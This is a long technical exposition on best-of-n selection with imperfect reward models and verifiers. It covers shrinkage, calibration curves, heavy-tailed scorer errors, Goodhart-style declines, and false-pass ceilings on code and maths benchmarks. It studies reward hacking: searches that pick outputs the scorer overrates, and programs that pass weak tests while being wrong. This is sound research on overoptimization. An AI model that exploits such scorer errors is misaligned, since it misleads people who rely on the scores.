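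A prior over options also does not help when selecting among several measurements of one option. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a company that tests one change in several experiments and estimates its effect only from those that met the launch criteria. The paper notes that this estimate needs a further adjustment for selection. Asking a noisy judge to score an answer 20 times and reporting the highest score would create the same problem.

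Shrinkage corrects the user's estimate of the winner's quality, but it often doesn't change which candidate wins. Halving every score keeps the candidates in the same order, as does any other rule that always turns a higher score into a higher number, so the user gets the same answer. *Valuing Winners* (2026) observes that the loss from a bad choice depends only on which option one selects, not on its estimated value, so shrinkage that keeps the order doesn't reduce that loss.

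Shrinkage can change which candidate ranks first when some scores need to be shrunk more than others. Suppose true quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and the scorer's error has variance 4 on long answers and 0.25 on short ones. The shrinkage factors are then 0.2 and 0.8. A long answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 0.6, while a short answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6, so the short answer is the better choice despite its lower raw score.

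Different priors can also give a lower-scoring candidate the higher expected quality. If candidates come from two base models with average qualities of 0 and 1, and λ is 1/2 for both, a candidate from the weaker model that scores 2.4 has an expected quality of 1.2. A candidate from the stronger model that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1 + ½(2 − 1) = 1.5.

Shrinkage also matters when deciding whether to accept a change or keep the current version. Hu and Tang show that, with independent normal errors, one should accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds −μ × Var(error)/Var(effect), where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change. If the average change does 2 points of harm and the error has four times the variance of the true effects, the threshold is 8 points. But in complete self-improvement runs, none of the acceptance rules they tested, including a Bayesian one, reliably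 beat accepting any measured gain. Shrinkage is therefore better supported as a way to report gains than as a way to decide which changes to accept.

### Quality as an average over score ranks

The normal model assumes one particular relation between score and quality, but a more general result holds for any relation. To state it, we replace each candidate's score with its quantile u for that prompt, as in the derivation of the KL formula. The *calibration curve* Q(u) is the average true quality of candidates at quantile u.

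A candidate at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all have lower quantiles, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates can be the winner, which gives the density n·u^(n−1) used there. Averaging true quality over this density gives

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

where V(n) is the expected true quality of best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues set up this framework, and Gui and colleagues built their analysis on it. The identity assumes that scores don't tie, but it also works with random tie-breaking if one averages quality within each tied group.

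The scorer affects the result of best-of-n only through how it ranks the candidates for each prompt. Taking logarithms of the scores, doubling them, or adding a different constant for each prompt therefore doesn't change the result. Recalibration that preserves the order doesn't change it either, even if it makes the scores much better estimates of quality.

The identity also shows which part of the ranking matters most. At n = 64, the winner's quantile is below u with probability u^64, which equals one half at u = 0.989, so the winner is above the 98.9th percentile half the time. The halfway point is the 84th percentile at n = 4 and the 99.93rd at n = 1,000. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of candidates 47% of the time, but only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs include a candidate from that group. A test that compares random pairs therefore provides very little information about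 the candidates that a search over 64 tends to select.

Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more candidate. The new candidate matters only if it outscores the current best. The returned answer then jumps from the old winner's quantile to the new one's, and expected quality changes by however much Q rises or falls in between. A jump passes level u when all n existing candidates are below it and the new one is above it, which has probability u^n(1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q with these weights gives

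V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n(1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of the 101st candidate depends mainly on whether Q rises or falls near the 99th percentile.

### How the shape of Q limits the shape of the search curve

If the calibration curve Q never falls as the score quantile u rises, expected true quality never falls as n grows, because an additional candidate can only keep the selected output at the same quantile or move it to a higher one. In the normal model, for example, Q is 0.71 times the standard normal value at quantile u, so it rises all the way to the top. With other error distributions, Q can fall near the top, and then more search can lower expected true quality.

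If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) also has a single peak. An additional candidate can replace the winner with a higher-scoring one, which gains quality where Q is rising and loses it where Q is falling. As n grows, the winner is more likely to have a score near the top already, so the losses grow relative to the gains. Once the losses are larger, they remain larger at every higher n. If Q keeps falling up to the highest score, V(n) peaks at a finite n.

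For an invented example, let Q(u) = u − 0.8u^20. Quality rises with the score up to about the 86th percentile, then drops to 0.2 for the highest scores. The average of u^k for best-of-n is n/(n + k), so

V(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.8n/(n + 20).

Expected quality is 0.46 for a single sample, peaks at 0.67 with five candidates, and falls to 0.32 with 100. With 36 or more candidates, the search does worse than a random pick. This happens even though a higher score indicates higher quality over most of the range, and more than four-fifths of all candidates lie in the part where this holds.

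Gui and colleagues prove more generally that V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q, though it can have fewer. Their proof adapts Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial to the number of sign changes in its coefficients. They also prove a version for finite pools of candidates, so if a measured best-of-n curve rises and then falls, there must be a matching turn in the average quality of the pool's ranked candidates.

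The clear decline on MATH when the Tulu-3 reward model was given only the answers fits this account. The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer. When Tulu-3 was also given the questions, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

### In what sense is decline inevitable?

Khalaf and colleagues state in their main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", that as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. This leaves only the four patterns mentioned earlier.

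| Shape of Q as the score rises | True quality as n grows | Khalaf and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Usually rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Usually falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | Falls | Immediate decline |

The word "usually" corrects their account, which identifies the four cases by the slope of Q at its lowest and highest quantiles. The slope at the top determines what happens at large budgets, but the slope at the bottom can mislead about small ones, because even best-of-2 gives little weight to the lowest scores. Suppose Q climbs from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of scores and then declines steadily to 0. Its slope at the bottom is positive, yet expected quality drops from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.37 with two, and it stays below 0.50 with more.

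Outputs can keep improving with more search even when the scorer is imperfect, although the title may suggest otherwise. Steady improvement is one of the theorem's four cases, and it includes the normal model, in which every score has an error. A decline is inevitable if a search of some size has helped and Q falls at the very top. Even then, the theorem doesn't give the budget at which the decline begins, so the peak could lie far beyond any search that people can run in practice.

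The claim of at most one turning point is also too strong as they state it, for any bounded true reward. Suppose candidates are correct if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. A scorer might behave like this if it overrates polished wrong answers but also recognises a few unmistakably complete solutions. The probability that best-of-n returns a correct answer is then

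0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

This is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion does hold when Q turns at most once, as the result from Gui and colleagues shows.

A single peak makes the best budget much easier to find, and Khalaf and colleagues rely on it in HedgeTune, their method for setting the strength of selection. In their experiments, they trained reward models of 44 million parameters on a larger model's preferences, sometimes with 25% of the labels corrupted, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs true quality rose to a peak and then fell, while in others the scores conflicted with true quality from the start.

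Average accuracy across prompts can rise and fall more than once as the number of candidates grows, even if each prompt has a single peak. Gui and colleagues give the example of easy prompts that peak early and hard prompts that peak late. Suppose that for half the prompts the correct answers lie between the 50th and 90th score percentiles, and for the other half between the 99th and 99.99th. Average accuracy is 32% with three candidates, 15% with 25 and 47% with 500, before falling towards zero. Someone who stopped at the first peak would miss the higher one, and no single number of candidates would suit both kinds of prompt.

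## Which scorer errors make true quality fall?

At large budgets, more search helps only if quality still rises with the score among the highest-scoring candidates. This depends mostly on the scorer's largest errors. If large errors are rare enough, most extremely high scores belong to very good candidates; otherwise, most belong to ordinary candidates that the scorer badly overrates.

The *tail* of an error distribution describes how fast errors become rarer as they grow. Under a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, an error above 8 is about 50 billion times rarer than an error above 4. Under a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has exponential tails, it is 55 times rarer. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is only 7 times rarer. The first two distributions are *light-tailed*, because the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its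 size. The Student-t distribution is *heavy-tailed* and produces extreme values far more often.

### Good candidate or large error?

Suppose 20% of candidates are good, with a true quality of 1, and the rest are bad, with a true quality of 0. Each candidate's score is its quality plus an independent error. A candidate that scores 5 is either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 5. The odds that it is good are the original odds, 1 to 4, multiplied by how many times more likely an error of 4 is than an error of 5.

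With standard normal errors, an error of 4 is about 90 (e^4.5) times as likely as an error of 5, so the candidate is good with probability 96%. With Laplace errors of scale 1, the ratio is about 2.7 (e) and the probability is 40%. With Student-t errors (three degrees of freedom, scale 1), the ratio is 2.2 and the probability is 35%.

At a score of 10, a good candidate would have an error of 9 and a bad one an error of 10. The normal factor grows to about 13,000, so the candidate is almost certainly good. The Laplace factor is still e. The Student-t factor shrinks to 1.5, and the probability that the candidate is good drops to 27%. A higher score therefore raises the probability that the candidate is good under normal errors, leaves it unchanged under Laplace errors and lowers it under Student-t errors.

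Averaging these probabilities over the winning scores gives the share of best-of-n winners that are good.

| Budget n | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 39% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 40% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 40% | 23% |
| No limit | 100% | 40% | 20% |

With Student-t errors, the share of good winners peaks at just under 40% with about 15 candidates. It would be hard to tell this scorer from the one with Laplace errors in an experiment that stopped at 10 candidates. The three error distributions have the same scale parameter but different standard deviations (1, 1.41 and 1.73), so the differences with few candidates are partly due to the amount of noise.

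The scale of the error affects the limit only in the Laplace case, where halving it raises the limit from 40% to 65%. Halving the scale of the other two errors changes the results at each budget, but the limits remain 100% and 20%.

### The three regimes

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any true quality that is bounded above and below. It depends on the slope at which the logarithm of the error's probability density falls as the error grows. For a given score, one more unit of quality means one less unit of error, and the smaller error is more likely by a factor of about e to the power of this slope. For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the slope at an error of t is t/σ², which keeps growing with t. For a Laplace error of scale b, it is always 1/b. For a Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, it is roughly (ν + 1)/t when t is large, which shrinks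 towards zero as t grows.

| Slope for ever larger errors | Examples | True quality as n grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit | Normal | The highest possible |
| Settles at a positive constant | Laplace, logistic | Between the average and the highest |
| Shrinks to zero | Student-t, Pareto, log-normal | The base model's average |

The theorem applies when the error is independent of quality, the slope has a limit, and the base model has some chance of producing candidates close to the highest possible quality. If the slope tends to a constant λ, the candidates with extreme scores have the base model's distribution of quality, reweighted by e^(λr) for each quality level r. When λ = 0, the weights are all equal, so an extreme score gives no information about quality.

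With normal and Laplace errors, expected quality does not fall at any budget, because the slope of these errors never decreases. Gui and colleagues show that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If the slope of an independent error decreases anywhere, then for some mix of two quality levels, a higher score sometimes means lower expected quality.

The three regimes describe what happens as n grows without bound, and some of these limits are approached only at values of n far larger than practical searches use. Under normal errors in the example, the share of bad winners falls only from 14% to 7% when n rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Under Student-t errors, the advantage over a random pick eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). With ν = 3, increasing n tenfold roughly halves the advantage. With ν = 30, n^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 at n = 512, so the decline would be invisible in most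 experiments.

The heaviness of the tail also largely determines the budget at which true quality peaks. When half the candidates are good, Gui and colleagues calculate peaks at 5 candidates for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. The scale of the error mostly affects the height of the peak.

A high correlation between score and quality does not prevent the decline. In simulations with budgets up to 512, Gui and colleagues varied this correlation from 0.5 to 0.95. Quality rose and then fell at every correlation when the errors were Student-t with six or fewer degrees of freedom. They found no statistically supported fall with normal or Laplace errors. Higher correlation made the decline smaller and changed the budget at which it occurred.

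Even a small proportion of heavy-tailed errors can eventually make true quality fall. If a scorer's errors are normal except on one candidate in a million, where the error is heavy-tailed, nearly all the candidates with extreme scores will be those with heavy-tailed errors. The expected quality of the top-scoring candidate will then return to the average as the search grows, though a search over 10,000 candidates would barely show it.

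### What earlier theorems add

Quality need not have an upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how average quality changes when one keeps only candidates that score above a threshold and raises that threshold without limit. Their results also apply to best-of-n, because the winner is distributed like a random candidate that scores above the runner-up, and the runner-up's score rises without limit as n grows.

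Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which average quality returns to the base model's average:

- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite mean.
- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- Quality has a much lighter tail than the error. For some p > 1, the probability that quality exceeds t, multiplied by t^p, becomes negligible compared with the probability that the error exceeds t.

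Theorem 6 gives conditions under which average quality instead grows without limit. Quality and error are again independent, and quality has a finite mean but no upper bound. Large errors must also be so rare that, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 divided by the chance of an error above t tends to zero.

Normal errors satisfy this last condition, but Laplace errors do not. With scale 1, a Laplace error is 1/e times as likely to exceed t + 1 as to exceed t, for any positive t. Laplace errors are not subexponential either, so neither theorem covers them. They produce the 40% plateau, which shows that light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee that a large enough search finds the best outputs.

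The third condition of Theorem 5 matters because the effect of the error's tail depends on how heavy it is relative to the tail of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze the case where both follow power laws. If quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates approaches 1, because the most extreme scores come from extreme quality. This might happen in a search for fast programs if a few are thousands of times faster than the rest. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates becomes negative.

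El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this correlation to define their weak and strong laws. They keep the top fraction of candidates by score, measure the correlation between score and goal within that group, and shrink the fraction towards zero. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation is near zero and strong Goodhart if it is negative. For a goal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the correlation is exactly zero beyond some threshold, and average quality stays constant. With a power-law error, the correlation turns negative, and average quality rises, then falls back to its starting value.

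The negative correlation arises because when a power-law error exceeds a given value, the average excess is proportional to that value. A bad candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass the same score threshold, so among candidates that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher.

For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. When ρ = 0.99, this fraction is 14%, or roughly best-of-6. The rule assumes power-law errors and a bounded goal, so it would be far too cautious for a scorer with normal errors. Even a correlation of 0.99 gives little reassurance if the tail of the error distribution is unknown.

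They also calculated a log-normal case numerically and found that quality rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Log-normal errors belong to the third regime of Gui and colleagues, so quality would eventually have to return to the average after any second rise.

Correlation is an unreliable test of harm because it tends to zero even when quality and error are both normally distributed and quality keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore adds a "benign" category for cases where the correlation vanishes but quality still reaches its maximum. It also redefines the other categories by what happens to average quality, which is closer to what a user of best-of-n wants to know.

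### Why the KL result does not apply directly

Developers who train a model with reinforcement learning often penalise KL divergence from the base model to limit the damage from errors in the reward. In the best-known result of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

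Suppose the base model's scores follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The probability of a score above one million is then about 10^−18. Suppose a new model raises that probability to one in 100,000 and slightly scales down the probability of all other outputs to compensate. Its average score is at least 10 higher, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.0003 nats. The two models have almost the same distribution of outputs, so if quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly have changed.

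Best-of-n cannot produce this distribution. It multiplies the probability of an output by at most n, while the example multiplies the probability of extreme outputs by about 10^13. With 10^13 candidates, best-of-n would have a KL divergence of about 29 nats.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, make this contrast precise using Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. For best-of-n, the order-2 divergence is at most log(n²/(2n − 1)), which grows like log n. They assume that the probability of a score beyond t in either direction is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. The exponent θ is 2 for normal tails, 1 for exponential tails and below 1 for heavy tails. The expected score of best-of-n then grows no faster than (log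 n)^(1/θ).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n does not show severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour under such tails. This is correct for failures in which the score becomes very large at almost no KL divergence. But the bound limits only the score, so true quality can still fall. For example, if quality is bounded and an independent error has θ = 1/2, the score grows no faster than (log n)², but the error belongs to the third regime, and expected quality eventually returns to the base model's average. The bound also excludes power-law tails, such as those of Student-t errors, where the largest of n errors grows like n^(1/ν).

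### When the error depends on quality

Independence between a scorer's errors and true quality is a strong assumption. A scorer may rate clear, correct answers consistently but give confused ones widely varying scores. In that case, even normally distributed errors can make the search select answers that are worse on average than a random pick.

Suppose true quality is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The scorer's errors are normally distributed and average zero at every quality level, but their standard deviation is 2 for the worst candidates, 1 for the middle ones and 0.5 for the best. The score correlates with quality at about 0.5. Average quality is 0.58 among candidates that score 1, but it falls to 0.19 at a score of 2, −0.84 at 3 and −0.98 at 4. About one candidate in 125 scores above 3, so a search over 300 candidates usually selects one of these and does much worse than a random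 pick, whose quality averages 0.

Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and their standard deviation is largest at one particular quality level, then expected quality tends to that level as n grows, whether that level is the best or the worst. The logarithm of a normal density with standard deviation σ falls by about s²/(2σ²) at an error of s. A larger σ reduces this drop by an amount proportional to s², while higher quality reduces it only by an amount proportional to s. At extreme scores the first reduction is always larger, so the top-scoring output most likely comes from the quality level with the largest σ.

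In the simulations, candidates' true quality was spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. When the scorer's errors varied most for bad candidates, the true quality of the chosen candidate rose and then clearly fell as the search budget grew in four of six settings. The largest fall was 1.94, which made the chosen candidate worse than a random pick. One of the scorers that caused a fall still ranked random pairs correctly 83% of the time. When errors varied most for good candidates, quality was highest at the largest budget, 512, in all six settings.

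Kwa and colleagues give a related warning in a footnote. In their example, quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. If the error were independent of quality, selecting for ever higher scores would raise quality without limit. Here quality stays bounded, because only mediocre candidates receive large errors. The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the error is normal and independent of quality within the band, so candidates with very high scores tend to be near the band's upper end.

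El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the scorer's errors have mean zero and the same variance at every quality level, but a heavier tail at worse levels. As selection gets stronger, expected true quality falls without limit. A test that measured only the mean and variance of the errors at each quality level would miss the heavier tail.

Expected quality can keep rising even when quality and error are correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where the two are jointly normal. If quality has the larger variance, expected quality grows without limit as search increases. Average quality is a linear function of the score in this model, so expected quality can rise throughout the search or fall throughout it, but it cannot rise and then fall. Correlation between quality and error is therefore not enough to explain a rise followed by a fall.

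In their second example, lighter-tailed errors do more harm, which reverses the usual ranking. Quality follows an exponential distribution, and candidates with quality near zero receive the largest errors. The error's overall distribution is a power law with exponent b, so a larger b means a lighter tail. As the score threshold m rises, average quality falls towards zero in proportion to m^(−(b−1)). Doubling the threshold divides quality by 4 when b = 3 and by 16 when b = 5. The lighter tail does more harm because a given large error is stronger evidence that quality is close to zero. This constructed example does not show how real scorers behave, but it rules out any general claim that lighter tails are safer.

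### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The OpenAssistant scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

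Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, while ordinary outputs averaged 0.33. It was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02. They found no sign of the extreme scores that would make the KL failure possible, although they could search only a tiny fraction of all sequences.

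These results are consistent with light tails, but they don't establish what best-of-n would do. A sample of 16,000 texts gives little evidence about errors that affect one candidate in a million. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, which these texts were not.

The measurements also describe the score rather than the error that the theorems concern. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely, because extreme values of quality and error would have to cancel out. This is reasonable if the score is in the same units as quality, but a reward model's units are largely arbitrary. Mapping heavy-tailed scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order would remove the heavy tail, but best-of-n would still return the same answers.

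The shape of the score distribution alone is a poor guide to whether more search will lower true quality. In Gui and colleagues' survey of 65 pairs of task and reward model, a measure of how far the top scores spread out did worse than chance at predicting where a smaller budget would help. The term "heavy tail" also changes meaning with the scale of the scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), which adapts selection to the tail of each prompt's scores, rescales those scores to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the term for prompts where many candidates score near the maximum.

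Independent, light-tailed errors of the kind in Theorem 6 also cannot explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality. They say it is also possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too. A reward model can mislead a search even when its tails appear light. Both model families that Kwa and colleagues measured have done so, OpenAssistant on school mathematics and Starling on programming.

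The best evidence for dependence comes from tasks with checkable answers. Yano and colleagues used six newer reward models to score 10,000 responses to each problem, across 2,878 pairs of problem and base model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This pattern can make a search fail even when errors are normally distributed. It does not prove that the highest scores belong to incorrect answers, because a difference in variance across all responses may not persist in the extreme tail.

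## What changes when an answer is simply right or wrong?

In many tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, as when a program meets its specification or doesn't. The expected quality of a search is then the probability that it returns a right answer, which depends on a few rates that researchers can measure. As the search considers more candidates, this probability levels off with a pass/fail verifier, usually below 100%, but with graded scores it can also fall, in some cases towards zero.

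### The false-pass ceiling

Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly with probability p. A verifier accepts a right answer with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-pass rate). One sample is right and passes with probability p·TPR, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)·FPR. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

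p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

This formula doesn't depend on the budget n. A larger search is more likely to find an answer that passes, but a passing answer has the same chance of being right whether it came first or thousandth. If TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.05, the ceiling is 82% for a problem with p = 0.2 and 49% for one with p = 0.05.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact result for any budget as the ceiling multiplied by the probability that at least one candidate passes. The table applies this formula to this verifier, counting a search in which nothing passes as a failure. It also shows pass@n, the probability that at least one of the n candidates is right.

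| Budget n | Returns a right answer, p = 0.05 | pass@n, p = 0.05 | Returns a right answer, p = 0.2 | pass@n, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 18% | 20% |
| 10 | 30% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| 50 | 48% | 92% | 82% | 100% |
| 100 | 49% | 99% | 82% | 100% |

On the harder problem, a batch of 100 almost always contains a right answer, but the search returns a wrong one half the time.

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR, which is 18 here. On the harder problem, this raises the odds from 1:19 to 18:19, which gives the ceiling of 49%. Halving the false-pass rate would raise the ceiling to 65%, while accepting every right answer would raise it only to 51%. To reach 99% on this problem, the verifier would need a false-pass rate of about 0.05%, which means passing one wrong answer in 2,000.

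Rejecting right answers does more harm when the budget is small. In Iyengar's data on a software-repair agent, keeping only patches that a language-model verifier rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent made one attempt, because a rejected patch had no replacement. Accepting wrong answers does less harm at small budgets, since Iyengar proves that these false passes reduce the probability of success by at most n times the false-pass rate, where n is the number of attempts.

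Language models acting as judges can have high false-pass rates. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of right answers but also 51% of wrong ones, so a pass less than doubled the odds that an answer was right.

Taking a majority vote among judges raises the ceiling only if it raises TPR/FPR, and it may not, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls to random judges accepted 95.5% of right answers, slightly more than a single call, but it also accepted more of the wrong ones (53.4%), and the ceiling hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers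 than one call and raised success by 4.8 percentage points at n = 64.

### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), measured the ceiling on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as a proxy for true correctness. For most models they used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

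One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer. The program passed because the original tests contained only integers, but it would turn 2.5 into 2.

Weaker models had lower ceilings because a larger share of their programs that passed the original tests was wrong. The relation between a model's strength and this share was close to linear across several model families. Some models' passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models can't match a single GPT-4o attempt however many samples they draw. The models are old, but the same limit applies to any pair of models with these rates.

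The ceilings are estimates because they leave out tasks on which a model produced no passing program. Command Light, the weakest model, produced none on a substantial share of HumanEval tasks, even after 1,000 attempts at each. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks considered, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the link with model strength was stronger on these tasks.

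Stroebl and colleagues describe weaker models as having a higher "false positive rate", by which they mean the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. The false-pass rate, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, is higher for stronger models. Iyengar calculated it from the same released programs and found that on HumanEval+ it was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The two papers measure different quantities, although Iyengar presents this finding as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result.

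Both findings can be true because stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are harder to catch. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its passing programs are correct. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 78% of its passing programs are correct. A false-pass rate measured on one base model can therefore be badly wrong for another.

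Resetting the pass threshold can remove this effect for reward models that have one, but a fixed test suite has no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from a large and a small Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 did.

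### Putting a price on false passes

More attempts never lower the probability of returning a right answer in this setting, but they can lower the value of the search if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a reward of 1, each false pass a penalty, and a score of 0 when nothing passed. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

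The reason is that later attempts go mostly to hard tasks. An appendix to the paper models this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Each attempt has a 0.87 probability of success on 58% of tasks and a 0.13 probability on the other 42%. Every right program passes, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the results attempt by attempt, with the search on each task stopping at the first pass.

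| Attempt | Share of tasks still unsolved at its start | Right among programs that pass on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% |

If a correct program earns 1 and a false pass carries a penalty of c, another attempt is worthwhile only if a passing program is right with probability above c/(1 + c). For a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50% and two attempts are worthwhile. For a penalty of 4, it is 80% and only one attempt is worthwhile. For a penalty of 10, it is 91% and no attempts are worthwhile.

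These results assume that the system can return nothing without penalty. If the user would get an unchecked program instead of nothing, stopping early avoids fewer wrong answers and can be worse than continuing. The measured best number of attempts also varied between model families. Code Llama's share of false passes rose slowly, for reasons Stroebl and colleagues could not explain, so its best number of attempts was often much higher.

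### Graded scores and the ROC curve

Each threshold on a graded score gives a pass/fail verifier. The *ROC curve* plots these verifiers' true positive rates against their false-pass rates. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes, to the top right, where everything passes.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given problem, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on p, n and this curve. A wrong answer wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score below it. Let ψ(F) be the share of all candidates that score below the threshold with false-pass rate F. Averaging over the wrong answers gives

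accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF.

Small and large searches depend on the curve in different ways. Going from one candidate to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the whole curve and equals the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. For very large n, only the slope at the bottom-left corner matters. If the curve leaves that corner with slope m, accuracy tends to

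m·p / (m·p + 1 − p).

This limit is the false-pass ceiling with m in place of TPR/FPR. A scorer with m = 20 has a limit of 51% on a problem with p = 0.05. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

The slope of the ROC curve at any point is the ratio of right to wrong answers at that score, adjusted for how common each is overall. It therefore gives the same information as the calibration curve Q. If the slope never increases from left to right, Q never falls. Accuracy can therefore decline only if the slope increases somewhere, as Dorner and colleagues prove.

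They tested the formula on individual GSM8K questions, using Qwen and Llama models to write the answers and to score them. The predictions closely matched simulated best-of-n. This is better evidence that the algebra is correct than that the formula can forecast, because they estimated the ROC curves from the same 1,000 answers they used in the simulations. On one question, several scorers gave almost identical accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter scorer also did equally well at small budgets but not at larger ones.

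Dorner and colleagues prove a result much like Gui and colleagues' theorem on finite measurements. If the accuracy of best-of-n approaches a limit below 100% as n grows, there are other scorers that fit the measurements almost as well, some with a limit of 0% and others with a limit of 100%. Assuming in advance that accuracy never declines as n grows rules out an unexpected fall, but not an unexpected rise to 100%.

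Taking the top-scoring answer can be better or worse than choosing at random among answers that pass. Iyengar compared the two using Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many verifiers. On MATH-500, taking the top Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy, against about 81% for a random choice among answers the judges accepted. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, against 46–49% for a random choice among answers accepted by a single judge call.

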